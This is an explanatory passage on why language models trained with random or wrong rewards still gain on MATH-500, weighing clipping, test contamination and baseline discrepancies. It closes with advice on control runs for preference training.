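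Most training results are harder to interpret, because a model can improve even when the rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a method in which a model attempts mathematics problems, a program rewards correct answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. They replaced the correct rewards with worse ones and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps. They measured the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

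| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Anyone who trained this model on a new kind of reward and saw a 20-point improvement could easily have credited the reward. Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods that use little or no labelled data. Both consistently improved Qwen models but often failed to improve others. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

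Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing computer code, though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on spurious rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. This increase can't fully explain the improvement in accuracy, because if accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have added only 11.5 percentage points.

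The first version of the paper did not settle on a mechanism. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the model. Suppose the rule stops rewarding any increase in a word's probability beyond 20%. A word with a probability of 90% can't reach that limit, since probabilities can't exceed 100%, but a word at 10% reaches it at 12%. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards would cancel out on average. Clipping removes more of the upward pushes on unlikely words, so training tends to strengthen whatever the model already did often, which for Qwen included a useful habit.

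Others suspect that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen and the lack of gains on Llama, and attributes the gains to leaked test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On problems that had not leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that the training activates shortcuts to memorised answers.

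Leakage doesn't seem to explain all the gains from random rewards. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that random rewards can help outside contaminated settings. They find that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that this alone isn't enough to improve them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, their study also found gains in models other than Qwen and judged the clipping effect too small to act as a training signal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that coin-toss rewards raised an intermediate version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training prompts contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random text instead of a problem. The 68.5% is the best result, so it overstates the typical gain, but it shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

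The starting scores are also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results and found discrepancies. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also concludes that a formatting mismatch probably made the untrained Qwen model look worse than it was. If so, part of the gain came from learning the expected format. The companion page *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that replacing the default prompt with an irrelevant one improved the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training.

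### Comparison runs for training on preferences

These experiments used mathematics problems with checkable answers, so they can't tell us how much random rewards would improve a model's writing or manners. They do show that improvement after training isn't by itself evidence that the reward was informative. A recovered constitution used as a reward needs comparison runs. Suppose a model wins 50% of comparisons with a rival before training, and that otherwise identical training runs give these results:

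| Reward during training | Win rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Judge with the recovered constitution | 62% |
| Judge with a constitution recovered from shuffled labels | 60% |
| Judge with no constitution | 59% |
| Coin toss | 54% |

Of the 12-point headline gain, four points came from the training process and five from the judge's own preferences. Only the rest depends on what people chose. A researcher who ran only the coin-toss control would credit the constitution with eight points.

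The coin flip should reward answers as often as the judge does, since the share of rewarded answers can affect how fast a model changes. Each kind of reward should also be tested in several runs and on at least one model from another family. The untrained model should get the best prompt available, or improvements that a better prompt would have produced will be attributed to training.

Some methods train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward. The equivalent control shuffles the labels and leaves the responses unchanged. A model may still improve with shuffled labels, because it trains on thousands of competent answers whichever ones are labelled as preferred.
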